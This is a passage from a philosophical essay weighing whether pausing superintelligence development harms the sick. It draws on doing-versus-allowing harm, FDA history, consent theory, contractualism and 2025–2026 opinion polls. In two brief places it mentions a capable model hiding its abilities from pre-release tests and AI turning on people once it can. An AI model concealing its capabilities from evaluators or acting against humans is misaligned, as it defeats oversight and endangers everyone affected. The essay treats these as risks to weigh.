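In the debate on Bostrom's paper, one reader argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. Another objected to the word "harm", arguing that a cancer patient can sue the factory whose emissions caused the cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure, or the agency that refused to fund the work. This reader held that the disease kills the patient, and that nobody has a right to the results of scientists' work unless the public has already paid for it.

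Lawsuits are a weak test of whether slowing AI harms the sick, because people usually can't sue a legislature for passing a law that delays a cure, however foolish the law is. The first reader made a similar point and added that a patient who dies waiting is dead whether we call the delay a harm or a failure to help. The critic then conceded that someone who dies suffers a harm, and narrowed the objection to who is responsible for it.

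Delay could still be wrong even if it only lets people die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases that Rachels devised. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people struggle to see a moral difference between what the two men do.

The philosopher Warren Quinn argues that the distinction between harming and failing to help is about how much justification an act needs, which is separate from how bad the act is when it is unjustified. Police can enter a home for reasons that would not excuse an ordinary citizen, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than a citizen's. By the same reasoning, delaying a cure may need less justification than killing someone, but a delay without good reason could be just as wrong.

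The choice of words also affects people's judgment. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one plan would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When told that 400 people would die under the same plan, only 22 per cent chose it. Describing the effect of a pause in AI as "forgone benefit" or "lives lost" could similarly affect how people judge the pause.

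The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks there is usually a correct baseline, which is what would happen if the person did not intervene. By that test, the scientist who retires lets patients die, because they would die if she did nothing. A government ban looks different, because if the government did nothing, companies would carry on with their research and the cure might arrive.

### Blocking a lifeguard

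The reader who called delay a harm illustrated this point with a surgeon held at gunpoint while the patient dies. Even the critic agreed that the gunman harms the patient. Similarly, a person who holds back a willing lifeguard seems to do something worse than a swimmer who lets a man drown. Recreation Law's *Stopping a rescue when someone is willing to perform may create liability* (2011) describes an American case in which the defendants argued that they could not be liable for preventing a rescue if they had no duty to carry one out. The court treated liability for preventing a rescue as separate from the duty to carry one out.

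Philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases. Philippa Foot says that removing an obstacle to harm "enables" it, which she counts as a way of allowing harm, while Quinn and Jonathan Bennett count it as doing harm. Two examples from Jeff McMahan suggest that neither answer fits every case. In one, a person leaps from a burning building and an enemy pulls away the net that a firefighter has put underneath, which looks like killing. In the other, someone learns that their accountant is about to give a tenth of the caller's own income to save lives in a poor village, and phones to stop him. This looks like letting die, even though the caller also acted to stop a rescue.

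On McMahan's account, withdrawing protection counts as merely allowing harm, rather than doing harm, only if the person who withdraws it also provided it. The protection must also either not be working yet or need further effort from that person to keep working.

Under McMahan's test, a company that pauses its own research lets patients die rather than harming them, because it withholds help that it was going to provide itself and that has not yet reached anyone. The same is true of a government that stops funding its own AI research. But a government that forbids a private company to continue is blocking someone else's help, which counts as doing harm if the test covers help that doesn't exist yet. A year's delay may therefore be easier to justify when companies choose it than when a government orders it, even if the same patients die.

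Other philosophers treat blocking a rescue as a separate category. Matthew Hanser thinks it is no worse than letting someone die, other things being equal, unless the victim needs resources that don't belong to the blocker. AI companies' chips and laboratories don't belong to the government, so this exception could cover a ban. Timothy Hall thinks much depends on who has a right to the resource. Patients have no obvious right to a company's future discoveries, so on his view the company may have a clearer complaint against a ban than the patients do.

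Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place blocking a rescue between doing harm and allowing it. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid blocking a rescue than to avoid letting someone die, but less than to avoid killing. In the earlier example, if blocking a rescue is twice as hard to justify as an ordinary failure to save, and killing is still five times as hard, the break-even figure for a year's delay is 0.3 points.

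The ban could wrong the sick even if, as its defenders might say, companies never owed anyone a cure. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* argues that the duty to rescue comes from a direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim, and an AI company has no such encounter with most future patients. But even if an off-duty lifeguard has no duty to save a drowning man, it would still be wrong to hold her back.

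The uncertainty of the cure doesn't fully excuse a ban either. A poisoner whose poison has a 20 per cent chance of failing still kills the victim when it works. A ban that removes only a chance of a cure is likely to lead to fewer deaths than if the cure were certain, but that doesn't turn the ban into a failure to help.

### When the rescue endangers other people

In most of these examples, the rescue endangers nobody. Suppose instead that the lifeguard can reach the drowning man in time only by driving a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers, and a harbour guard stops her. The guard wrongs the drowning man only if the lifeguard was entitled to drive through the swimmers.

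If the boat would certainly kill a swimmer, she probably was not. Kamm imagines a driver taking five people to hospital for protection against poisonous snakes. He can arrive in time only by driving over a healthy person blocking the road, which seems wrong even though the five will otherwise die. A police officer who stopped the car would prevent five rescues, but few people would call the officer a murderer.

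A rescue that only might hurt someone is harder to judge. Ambulances speeding through towns occasionally hit people, but banning them for that reason would be indefensible. A pedestrian faces a tiny risk from ambulances and may need one herself, so the service lowers her overall chance of dying.

Launching superintelligence early would not necessarily lower the overall risk of death for everyone it endangers. A healthy twenty-year-old has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying during a year's wait, so launching now raises her overall risk if waiting would make the launch safer by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If the wait would remove half a percentage point of risk, a crude count of expected deaths would still favour launching now, but doing so would put healthy young people in greater danger.

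Supporters of speed could argue against a ban by distinguishing between doing harm and allowing it. A government that permits a dangerous launch only allows a company to take the risk, while one that forbids the launch actively blocks a rescue. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, perhaps governments should not intervene.

But by the same reasoning, the police should not stop a surgeon who is about to kill a healthy person and use her organs to save five patients. Protecting people from one another's dangerous acts is a large part of a government's job, and doing it sometimes means a rescue fails. This defence of a ban still depends on the size of the danger. If the launch carried a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, banning it would be much closer to pulling away the net.

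The reason for blocking the rescue seems to matter too. McMahan considers a firefighter who moves the net from under one falling person to catch five others. He counts this as letting the one person die, and Samuel Rickless would say the same if a passer-by moved the net. A government that slows AI to protect the rest of the population is more like that passer-by than the enemy in the first version. The comparison fails if the delay doesn't make anyone safer.

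### The two errors of a drug regulator

Governments already keep potentially lifesaving medicines off the market until companies have tested them. A drug regulator can err by approving a dangerous drug or by delaying a good one.

Thalidomide is the best-known case of the first mistake. Companies sold it in many countries from the late 1950s as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve it without better evidence of safety, which spared most American families. In 1962 Congress responded to the scandal by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The extra trials protected patients from bad drugs but also made good ones more likely to arrive late.

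Doctors can identify the patients a bad drug has injured, but often nobody can tell which patients a delayed drug would have saved, because they die of a disease they already had. A regulator can therefore expect public hearings and lawsuits after approving a bad drug, but may hear no complaint after delaying a good one.

Suppose a drug would save 10,000 lives a year and the regulator asks for another six months of testing. If the drug is good, the delay means 5,000 more people die. The extra testing is worth the delay if it has about a one-in-twenty chance of revealing a fault that would have killed 100,000 people. A regulator worried mainly about blame might demand the testing even if the chance were one in a thousand.

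The victims of delay became much easier to see during the AIDS epidemic, because patients and their friends organised. The protest group ACT UP began in New York in March 1987 and demanded faster access to experimental drugs. In May that year, the FDA issued a rule that let seriously ill patients receive promising drugs outside clinical trials before approval. In July 1988, it began allowing people to import small amounts of unapproved medicines for their own use.

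On 11 October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Later that month the agency published rules that allowed it to approve drugs for life-threatening illnesses after the second of the usual three stages of human trials. Officials had been preparing these rules before the protest, so the activists don't deserve all the credit.

In 1989, activists also won support for a "parallel track", which let people who could not join a trial get the experimental drug while the trial continued. The AIDS drug ddI reached patients this way later that year. A 1992 rule let the FDA approve drugs for serious illnesses on early signs of benefit, such as a change in blood counts, but required companies to confirm the results afterward.

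Activists sometimes opposed faster approval. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former members of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to approve the HIV drug saquinavir early without a larger trial. Its members worried that patients would take drugs without knowing whether they prolonged life. Other activists strongly disagreed. So even people with an urgent interest in new treatments can reasonably want to wait for better evidence.

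American judges have also considered whether drug regulation unlawfully prevents rescue. Abigail Burroughs died of cancer in 2001, aged 21, after failing to get experimental drugs. A group named after her later argued that dying patients had a constitutional right to buy such drugs, citing the old legal rule against preventing life-saving aid. In 2007 a federal appeals court rejected the argument, with two judges dissenting. The majority said that the rule protects aid that is necessary to prevent harm, and that nobody had yet shown these drugs were safe, let alone effective. The ruling doesn't settle the moral question, but blocking a treatment that hasn't been shown to work is different from holding back a lifeguard.

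### What the comparison misses

People who die shortly before an AI cure arrives would be as hard to identify as the victims of a slow drug approval. So would the people saved by a successful pause, because nobody could be sure that a catastrophe would have happened without the pause. AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to launch early, so the bias towards delay that critics see in drug regulators might not apply to AI.

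More importantly, the two choices put different people at risk. A dying patient who takes an untested drug mostly risks her own life. She may make it harder for researchers to run a proper trial, but she doesn't expose anyone else to the drug. Launching superintelligence early would also endanger people who had declined the risk, including patients who preferred to wait, which raises the question of whether anyone may expose them to it without their consent. Regulators can also withdraw a harmful drug after the first injuries, but no one could correct a mistake that killed everyone.

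The activists' example therefore supports giving dying patients early access to AI-designed medicines much more than it supports launching a dangerous AI early to design them.

### Does "murder" follow?

Murder normally involves an intention to kill, or at least extreme indifference to human life. A driver who accidentally kills someone hasn't committed murder. Similarly, a ban on AI could count as doing harm on McMahan's test without being murder, because its supporters foresee that some patients will die but don't want them to.

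The charge is still right that delay has a moral downside and that people who want to impose it owe the sick a justification. A government that bans other people's research owes a stronger justification than a company that pauses its own. Both should be able to explain how much danger the delay would remove and under what conditions the delay would end. A pause that no longer made anyone safer would lose that justification, and on Quinn's account, letting patients die without one could be as wrong as killing them.

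## Can people be exposed to this risk without their consent?

Russell's comparison to Russian roulette and Bostrom's to heart surgery differ most over consent, because only the heart patient chooses his own risk. For the surgery to match the case of AI, the surgeon would have to operate on everyone in the hospital at once, including visitors, newborns and patients who had refused, and they would either all live or all die.

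One reader objected that Bostrom's analysis ignores the patient's own preferences and lets a utilitarian planner set the date of the surgery. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that studying the trade-offs can help him make it. His analysis treats who should decide for humanity as a separate question and leaves it open. He also expects that the real decision won't come from the most legitimate process. This is a fair defence of the calculations, but it weakens the comparison with surgery, since surgeons are allowed to take large risks with their patients mainly because the patients agree.

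Patients consent to an operation's intended result as well as its risks. Another reader pointed out that many people, religious and otherwise, find the prospect of superintelligence and biological immortality repellent. Even if AI development succeeded, they would be like patients given an operation they had refused.

### A driver who asks

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi that reaches a canal bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver asks his passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether they should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

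Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. A new AI model can do much more good than saving five minutes, but it might also endanger eight billion people instead of four, and nobody knows the odds. Unlike Altman, the driver at least asks for consent. Häggström concludes that Altman has an even stronger duty to hold back.

The example is a little unfair to the other side, because five minutes is a trivial gain. If one of the relatives were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, the others might well agree to jump, but the driver should still ask them.

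People have taken chances with everyone's lives before. In 1945 the physicists building the first atomic bomb thought it very unlikely that a test would set fire to the atmosphere. Their written analysis ended by calling for more work on the question, but they went ahead without asking the public. Later work showed that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. Whether the physicists wronged anyone depends on whether it is wrong to take a chance with other people's lives even if no one is harmed. Most people think a drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong.

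Häggström doesn't demand zero risk, because that standard would forbid even crossing the street. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected 8,000 deaths, which he considers a lot for a single product. He still doesn't reject such a risk on that ground alone, because expected values become unreliable when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous loss.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for continuing to develop AI. His own is 2 per cent. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that plenty of other things could also wipe out humanity, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth that much risk. A 2 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 166 million expected deaths, roughly the number of people who now die of all causes in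 two years and eight months.

Häggström doesn't give a figure of his own, but he thinks the current risk is well into double digits and that developers should have to show it is small before they release a model. He also warns against applying the 2 per cent to each new model separately. If every release carried that risk, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive after 35 of them. Ten companies that each took the risk once would together create an 18 per cent chance of extinction. To keep the total at 2 per cent over 35 releases, each would have to carry a risk below about 0.06 per cent.

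These sums assume that each release adds a new and equal risk. If the danger comes mostly from one unknown, such as whether today's training methods produce AI that turns on people once it can, later releases may add much less risk. But later models are also more capable, so the fact that GPT-5 killed nobody is weak evidence that they are safe.

A Faust parameter describes only the risk of existential catastrophe that one person would accept. If Aaronson would accept a 2 per cent risk and his neighbour only 0.1 per cent, a launch with a 1 per cent risk would satisfy him and expose her to more risk than she accepts. But letting the most cautious person set the limit would give that person control over everyone's future.

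### Why everyone can't have a veto

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who works on risk, argues that if every affected person may refuse, no project that affects many people can go ahead. Even with 99.9 per cent of the world's adults in favour, several million would be against. He also argues that anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström accepts the argument and concludes that the medical idea of consent does not suit engineering on this scale.

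Informed consent is also a problem, because even people willing to take the risk would not know the odds. A heart surgeon can tell a patient the death rate from earlier operations. Häggström argues that the tests AI companies run before a release can't provide anything similar, since nobody can test a model in every situation it will encounter, and a clever enough model might hide what it can do.

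*Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) describes Hansson's view that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, though other considerations can override it. Hansson calls the task of saying when they do the "exemption problem". On this view, somebody has to explain why it is acceptable to expose this particular person, and it isn't enough to show that other people would gain more than that person stands to lose.

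According to Knutsson, exposing someone to a risk is worse if the possible harm is great, if the person hasn't agreed, if somebody else gets the benefit, or if the people who decide also profit. An early launch of superintelligence would have most of these features, although the people exposed might also share in the benefits.

The purpose of the risk matters too. Knutsson thinks it is right to drive an injured person to hospital a bit too fast to save her from lifelong pain, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, but unjustifiable to drive the same way just to make someone's pleasure more intense. By that standard, launching an AI to cure painful diseases is easier to defend than launching one to make comfortable people richer. But the extra risk to pedestrians in his example is marginal, so the example doesn't show that a 10 per cent chance of killing them would be justified.

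### Four substitutes for agreement

One possible exemption relies on hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they could be asked. Doctors give an unconscious accident victim a blood transfusion because she would surely want it. Perhaps a developer could likewise argue that sensible people would agree to a launch if they understood how much they stood to gain.

But hypothetical consent adds little to this argument. The accident victim would agree because she wants to live, and that wish is already a good reason to give her the blood. Similarly, if an early launch really were in everyone's interest, that would be a reason to launch, and imagining that everyone agreed would not strengthen it.

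Hypothetical consent is meant for people who can't answer, and most adults can say what they think about AI. A doctor may not put a feeding tube into a conscious, competent patient who refuses it, even if the risk is tiny and his refusal seems foolish. Even for patients who can't speak, asking what they would choose is an imperfect guide. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) discusses an argument that asking this often fails to give the morally right answer.

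In his 2026 attack on Bostrom's paper, Häggström calls it paternalistic to defend the paper by arguing that people who refuse the risk are confused about what they want, since most of them want to live longer. He can accept some kinds of paternalism, but not one that would give people very long lives at a 95 per cent risk of killing everybody. He also takes the paper's silence on consent as a sign of an elitist attitude. Bostrom's replies to his readers show that he had thought about who decides, but the objection to the paper itself is sound.

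Hansson's solution is a fair exchange of risks. He thinks it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk if this is part of an equitable social practice that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone benefits from driving, including people who don't drive but need food deliveries and ambulances.

A few AI companies endanger eight billion people, almost none of whom endanger the companies in return. Imposing this risk could still work to everyone's advantage if the benefits reached everyone, but nobody has guaranteed that for many people in poor countries. Even with guaranteed access, whether a person gains depends on the alternative. A healthy young woman may be better off with a launch at a 10 per cent risk than with no superintelligence ever, if success would give her centuries of life. But she may be much better off waiting five years for a launch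 at a 2 per cent risk. If so, and if waiting is a real option, launching now is hardly fair to her, even if it is better for her than never launching.

Compensation seems more promising, since governments and companies often pay people who live near airports or waste dumps. They would have to pay before the launch, because a failure would leave nobody alive to compensate. If a life is valued at $1 million, which is low by the standards of regulators in rich countries, each percentage point of risk would require $10,000 a person. That comes to $83 trillion for the whole world, or roughly two-thirds of a year's global output. The amount per percentage point may also rise with the risk, since someone who would take $10,000 to accept a 1 per cent chance of death might not take $500,000 to accept a 50 per cent chance.

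Paying people to accept the risk doesn't secure their consent unless they can refuse the payment, and letting them refuse gives them back a veto. The poor would also end up selling their safety for much less than the rich would.

That leaves majority approval, the standard Häggström proposes for the whole world. It is demanding but possible, and the people in favour would face the same danger they impose on the rest. But if two-thirds of the world said yes, the launch would still endanger about 2.8 billion people who hadn't. Majorities can't authorise everything, and few people think a vote could justify taking someone's kidney against their will. A majority vote for slowing would have a similar problem, because people close to death are always a minority and could be outvoted.

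### Could anyone reasonably object?

Contractualism takes each person's objections seriously without giving anyone a veto. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. In his view, an act is wrong if any principle that permits it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Whether a rejection is reasonable depends on how that person's objection compares with other people's objections to the alternatives. Contractualists usually compare these objections one person at a time, so a million small objections can't together outweigh a single large one.

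The size of a person's complaint about a risk depends on when she makes it. On the ex ante view, each person complains about her prospects beforehand, so a small chance of death gives her only a small complaint. On the ex post view, whoever is harmed complains afterward, and the complaint is as large as the harm.

Suppose an illness will leave each of a million children deaf in one ear. A vaccine prevents this but kills one child in 200,000, so about five will die, and no test can show which children are vulnerable. Beforehand, each child trades certain deafness in one ear for a risk of death about equal to a schoolchild's in a rich country over two or three weeks of ordinary life. Most parents would probably accept that trade, and on the ex ante version nobody can reasonably reject the vaccine. On the ex post version, five children die so that each of the others can hear with both ears.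 Being killed is far worse than being deaf in one ear, so using the vaccine seems wrong.

The philosopher Johann Frick uses vaccination cases of this kind to defend the ex ante version. The ex post version could forbid ordinary things that are good for everyone, such as air travel, because somebody will eventually die from them. Scanlon's book partly avoids this problem by letting the probability of harm affect how much care a person has to take, though a low probability doesn't weaken the victim's complaint. Airlines may fly over houses if they take every reasonable precaution. A company that skipped a year of safety work to stay ahead of a rival would fail that test for almost any risk worth worrying about.

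One problem with judging by prospects is that it seems to allow researchers to choose a few people by lot and perform fatal experiments on them, as long as everyone's chances of survival improve overall. Frick answers that an act must be justifiable to each person at every stage, given what is known by then. Once the researchers have drawn the names, they can't justify the experiment to the people they are about to kill. A lottery that killed 97 per cent of humanity to give long lives to the rest would fail for the same reason. Launching AI would not fail in this way, because the company never knows whom it will kill.

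The vaccine becomes more like AI if the only way to give it is to spray it over the whole town. Children who are already immune to the illness gain nothing from the spray but face the same one-in-200,000 chance of dying. Their complaint is much weaker than that of a child who would otherwise lose the hearing in one ear, so they can't reasonably reject the spraying. They clearly could reasonably reject it if the spray killed one child in ten.

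### One gamble for the young and the dying

Suppose that launching AI now carries a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that five more years of work would reduce this to 2 per cent. A successful launch would save both a healthy twenty-year-old and a patient with a 10 per cent chance of living another five years.

| | Chance of surviving if AI launches now | Chance of surviving if it launches in five years |
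|---|---|---|
| Healthy twenty-year-old | 90% | 97.7% |
| Dying patient | 90% | 9.8% |

Launching now lowers the young woman's chance of survival by about 8 percentage points, while waiting lowers the patient's by about 80. If only the strongest individual complaint counts, the patient's prevails, and it would continue to do so until the risk of launching now rose to about 46 per cent.

On this version of contractualism, one dying patient could reasonably reject the five-year delay on her own behalf alone. That is hard to believe, because at a risk of 10 per cent the delay would save more than 350 million lives on balance, even if AI would have prevented every death in those five years. Refusing to add up complaints protected individuals from the interests of many others in other cases, but here it lets one person put many others in danger. Frick allows that other moral considerations can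 outweigh contractualist ones, and this looks like a good case for letting them.

The comparison also depends on how much life the cure would give the patient. If it left her with an ordinary eight years of old age, launching now would give her about 4.5 more years on average than waiting, while the young woman, who has 60 years left, would lose about 4.9. The young woman's complaint would then be slightly stronger, and stronger still if killing someone is harder to justify than failing to save them.

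All of this also assumes that both people accept the same odds. Placani and Broadhead's *Risk and Responsibility in Context* explains that a probability can mean either how often something happens in a group of similar cases or how strongly a person believes it will happen. The figures for AI are degrees of belief, because nobody can count superintelligence launches the way doctors can count how many men over sixty have diabetes. If a company believes the risk is 2 per cent and the young woman believes it is 50, the company can't justify the launch to her just by citing its own opinion, and she can't stop it just by citing hers. Each needs evidence that the other has reason to accept. Because the company would be creating the danger, it seems fair to expect it to produce that evidence first.

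### The sick didn't agree to wait

Supporters of speed can also use the argument from consent against a pause. Nobody asked the sick whether they would accept one, and they could no more opt out of a worldwide ban than the healthy could opt out of a launch.

Arguments that rely on a veto fail because if one person could block a launch by refusing the risk, one patient could block a ban the same way, and both refusals can't be honored. Lack of consent is also not enough by itself to condemn either policy, since it applies to both.

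One answer is that people need consent to do something to others, but not to stop helping strangers. On this view, a company's decision to pause its own research is easier to defend than a government ban on other people's research.

Delaying AI leaves people able to change their minds. A government can ask its citizens every year whether to continue a pause, and their answer may change with the evidence. If a launch failed and killed everyone, nobody would be left to ask. But the delay is just as final for a patient who dies in the first year of a pause, when faster progress might have saved them.

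Delay also leaves more ways to compensate the people it harms. Governments that slow AI could spend more on ordinary medical research, or give dying patients earlier access to experimental drugs. These would be poor substitutes for a cure, but a company that launches an AI system can't offer the people who refused consent any way to avoid the danger.

Launching early and pausing are more alike in who decides and who gains. Company executives who launch early risk other people's lives for their own profit, though they would also die in a catastrophe. Healthy campaigners who win a long pause become safer while other people lose their chance of a cure. The sick become safer too, but in the example above, cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 2 is worth less than one percentage point to the dying patient, because she will probably not live to benefit.

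So both sides need to justify themselves to people who haven't agreed. The healthy have a strong objection to launching now if the risk is 10 per cent and five years of work would eliminate most of it, but a weak one if the risk is tiny and further work would barely change it.

### Children and people not yet born

About a quarter of the world's people are under fifteen. They can't give informed consent to an operation, so their parents decide for them, and the usual rule is that parents must act in the child's interest. In the example above, a parent following that rule for a healthy child would want to wait, because the child's prospects are at least as good as the twenty-year-old's. The parent of a child with a fatal illness would have good reason to want the launch now. But she can accept the risk only for her own child, and the launch would endanger everyone else's children too.

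Dying parents have a conflict of interest, since launching advanced AI early might save them while putting their children at risk. Many would put their children first, but a medical ethics committee would still hesitate to let a patient approve a risky procedure on her healthy son that might save her own life.

Children strengthen the case for caution somewhat because they have the most years to lose if the launch fails, had no part in creating the danger, and couldn't take part in any vote to approve the launch. Sick children have an equally strong complaint against needless delay, but there are far fewer of them.

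People who haven't been born yet are a harder case. About 130 million babies are born each year, so a five-year wait would add roughly 650 million people who would face the 2 per cent risk without having had a say. But they would have little reason to complain about the wait, because launching without it would have carried a one-in-ten chance that none of them would ever be born.

On most versions of contractualism, people who never exist have no complaint, but people who exist later can object to risks taken before they were born. If a botched launch left humanity alive but permanently under the control of an AI, every later generation would have a serious complaint against whoever took the risk. The unborn therefore count for more in this lesser catastrophe than in extinction, which is odd. Anyone who thinks they should count for more in extinction will have to justify that on grounds outside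 contractualism.

The living can also object to extinction because they want humanity to continue after them. Another reader of Bostrom's paper tested how much this would matter by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, this assumption lengthened the best delay from 8 months to 11 years and reduced each person's expected remaining life from about 1,120 years to 1,008.

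## What do the people spoken for want, and does it matter who speaks for them?

Pollsters know much more about what Americans want from AI than about what the sick or the global poor want. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey of US adults conducted on 17–23 February. YouGov asked about the pace of AI on 9–11 May (YouGov, 2026) and again between 29 May and 1 June (YouGov, 2026). Hardly anyone in these polls thought AI was moving too slowly.

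| US survey, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, early May | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov, late May | 65% | 22% | 1% |

The early May poll by The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,549 adult citizens, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Its answers add up to 100 per cent, while 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were unsure, which probably explains part of the difference. In Australia, Minderoo Foundation (2026) asked 2,010 adults in January whether the introduction of AI was "moving too fast, too slow", or going at about the right pace. Among people under thirty, 57 per cent chose "too fast", and older respondents were more likely to do so.

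Other pollsters made people choose between speed and care. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that in a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 per cent wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23 per cent preferred rapid advance. Balara (2025) describes a December 2025 Fox News survey in which eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Both questions make caution sound sensible, and neither, as reported, mentions people who might die waiting for a cure.

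Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, recruited from opt-in online panels on 10–11 June. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, by 66 per cent to 21, but preferred that ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17. Most of these voters seem to prefer conditions on AI to a halt.

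### Older people and the seriously ill

In most American polls, older people are more cautious about AI than younger people, although on Bostrom's calculations they should want it sooner. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of people aged 65 and over in the early May poll chose "too fast", the highest share of any age group. In the late May poll, 28 per cent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 per cent of older adults. But younger people's views on the speed of AI also tilt negative, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

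The Fox News survey is an exception, with voters under 30 more likely to want a slower pace and those over 65 more likely to want to forge ahead. The question presented speed as a way to beat China, so it may have measured attitudes to China as much as attitudes to AI.

Older people's caution about AI doesn't seem to come from low hopes for medicine. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each. In February and March, 63 per cent of people aged 65 and over expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, compared with 43 per cent of those under thirty. But in the summer survey, only 21 per cent of the older group expected a positive effect on the United States as a whole. Hopes for research may not extend to treatment, since Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*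 (2026) found Americans divided over AI's impact on health care.

Which age group is more worried about AI also depends on the question. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73 per cent of the oldest group were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of the youngest. But in Annenberg's summer survey, 47 per cent of those under thirty expected AI to harm the country, compared with 30 per cent of those over 65.

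None of these results show what dying patients want. Annenberg breaks its answers down by party, age and use of AI, and the AI Policy Institute's report does so by party, past vote, age and gender, but neither gives results by health. Even if they did, an ordinary national poll would include too few dying people to help much. About 3 million Americans die each year, a little over 1 per cent of adults, so a sample of 1,549 would include about 18 people in their last year of life, and probably fewer because very ill people are less likely to answer surveys. Even if all 18 wanted AI to go faster, "too slow" could still get only 2 per cent of answers.

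Someone would have to ask patients directly what they want. Relatives' guesses are a poor substitute. In a hospital study, Tsevat and colleagues found that many family members misjudged how much time patients would give up for better health.

### Would people take cures at the risk of extinction?

Views on today's pace of AI development are a weak guide to views on superintelligence. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the American research firm Bryson Gillette, comes closer to the real dispute. The firm surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It described "superhuman AI" to them and explained that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

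Of those surveyed, 58 per cent considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 22 per cent considered it a bad reason. Of the same people, 66 per cent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to build it, so at least 24 per cent must have accepted both reasons. But people rated each reason separately, so their answers don't show what chance of extinction they would accept in return for the cures. To find out, a survey could ask them to choose between, say, a launch now with a 10 per cent risk of extinction and a launch in five years with a 2 per cent risk, and tell them how many people might die during the wait.

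The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that 64 per cent of those surveyed wanted superhuman AI either delayed until developers could prove it safe and controllable, or never developed. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so it had a stake in the result, though its questionnaire mentioned both benefits and risks.

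An immediate pause was the second most popular approach to AI development in households with incomes below $50,000, behind slow, heavily regulated development, but it wasn't among the top three in households above $100,000. This doesn't fit the idea that caution is mainly for the well-off, though these are only rankings, so the groups may not be far apart. The 16 per cent of adults who would let companies build superhuman AI under current conditions were more likely to be Black than the sample as a whole, and were also younger and much more often male.

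### What people in poorer countries have said

Americans on low incomes are still rich by world standards. The best evidence from poorer countries is in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). In early 2025, Pew interviewed nationally representative samples face to face in countries including Kenya, Nigeria and India, and asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

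| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Had heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 12% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 17% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 14% |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |

People in the three poorer countries were much less worried than Americans, but only slightly more excited. Many had little basis for an opinion. In India and Kenya, fewer than half had heard even a little about AI, and about a quarter of Indians didn't answer the question about their feelings.

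Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues found that people in emerging economies are more positive about AI than people in rich ones, even after allowing for age and education (*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 2025). This is compatible with Pew's results, because people can be less worried than Americans but still more worried than excited.

Poll results in these countries depend heavily on how pollsters find people. Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries for Google in the autumn of 2025. In Nigeria, India and South Africa, it found them through online panels and "river sampling", which recruits people while they are using other websites. Such samples leave out anyone who isn't online and usually contain too many educated city dwellers, who are the most likely to have used AI.

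Many international surveys also ask about existing products. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services rose from 55 to 59 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, nervousness about AI rose most in India, by 14 points. A shopkeeper in Delhi can like a translation app and still not want superintelligence, or be nervous about the app and have no view on superintelligence.

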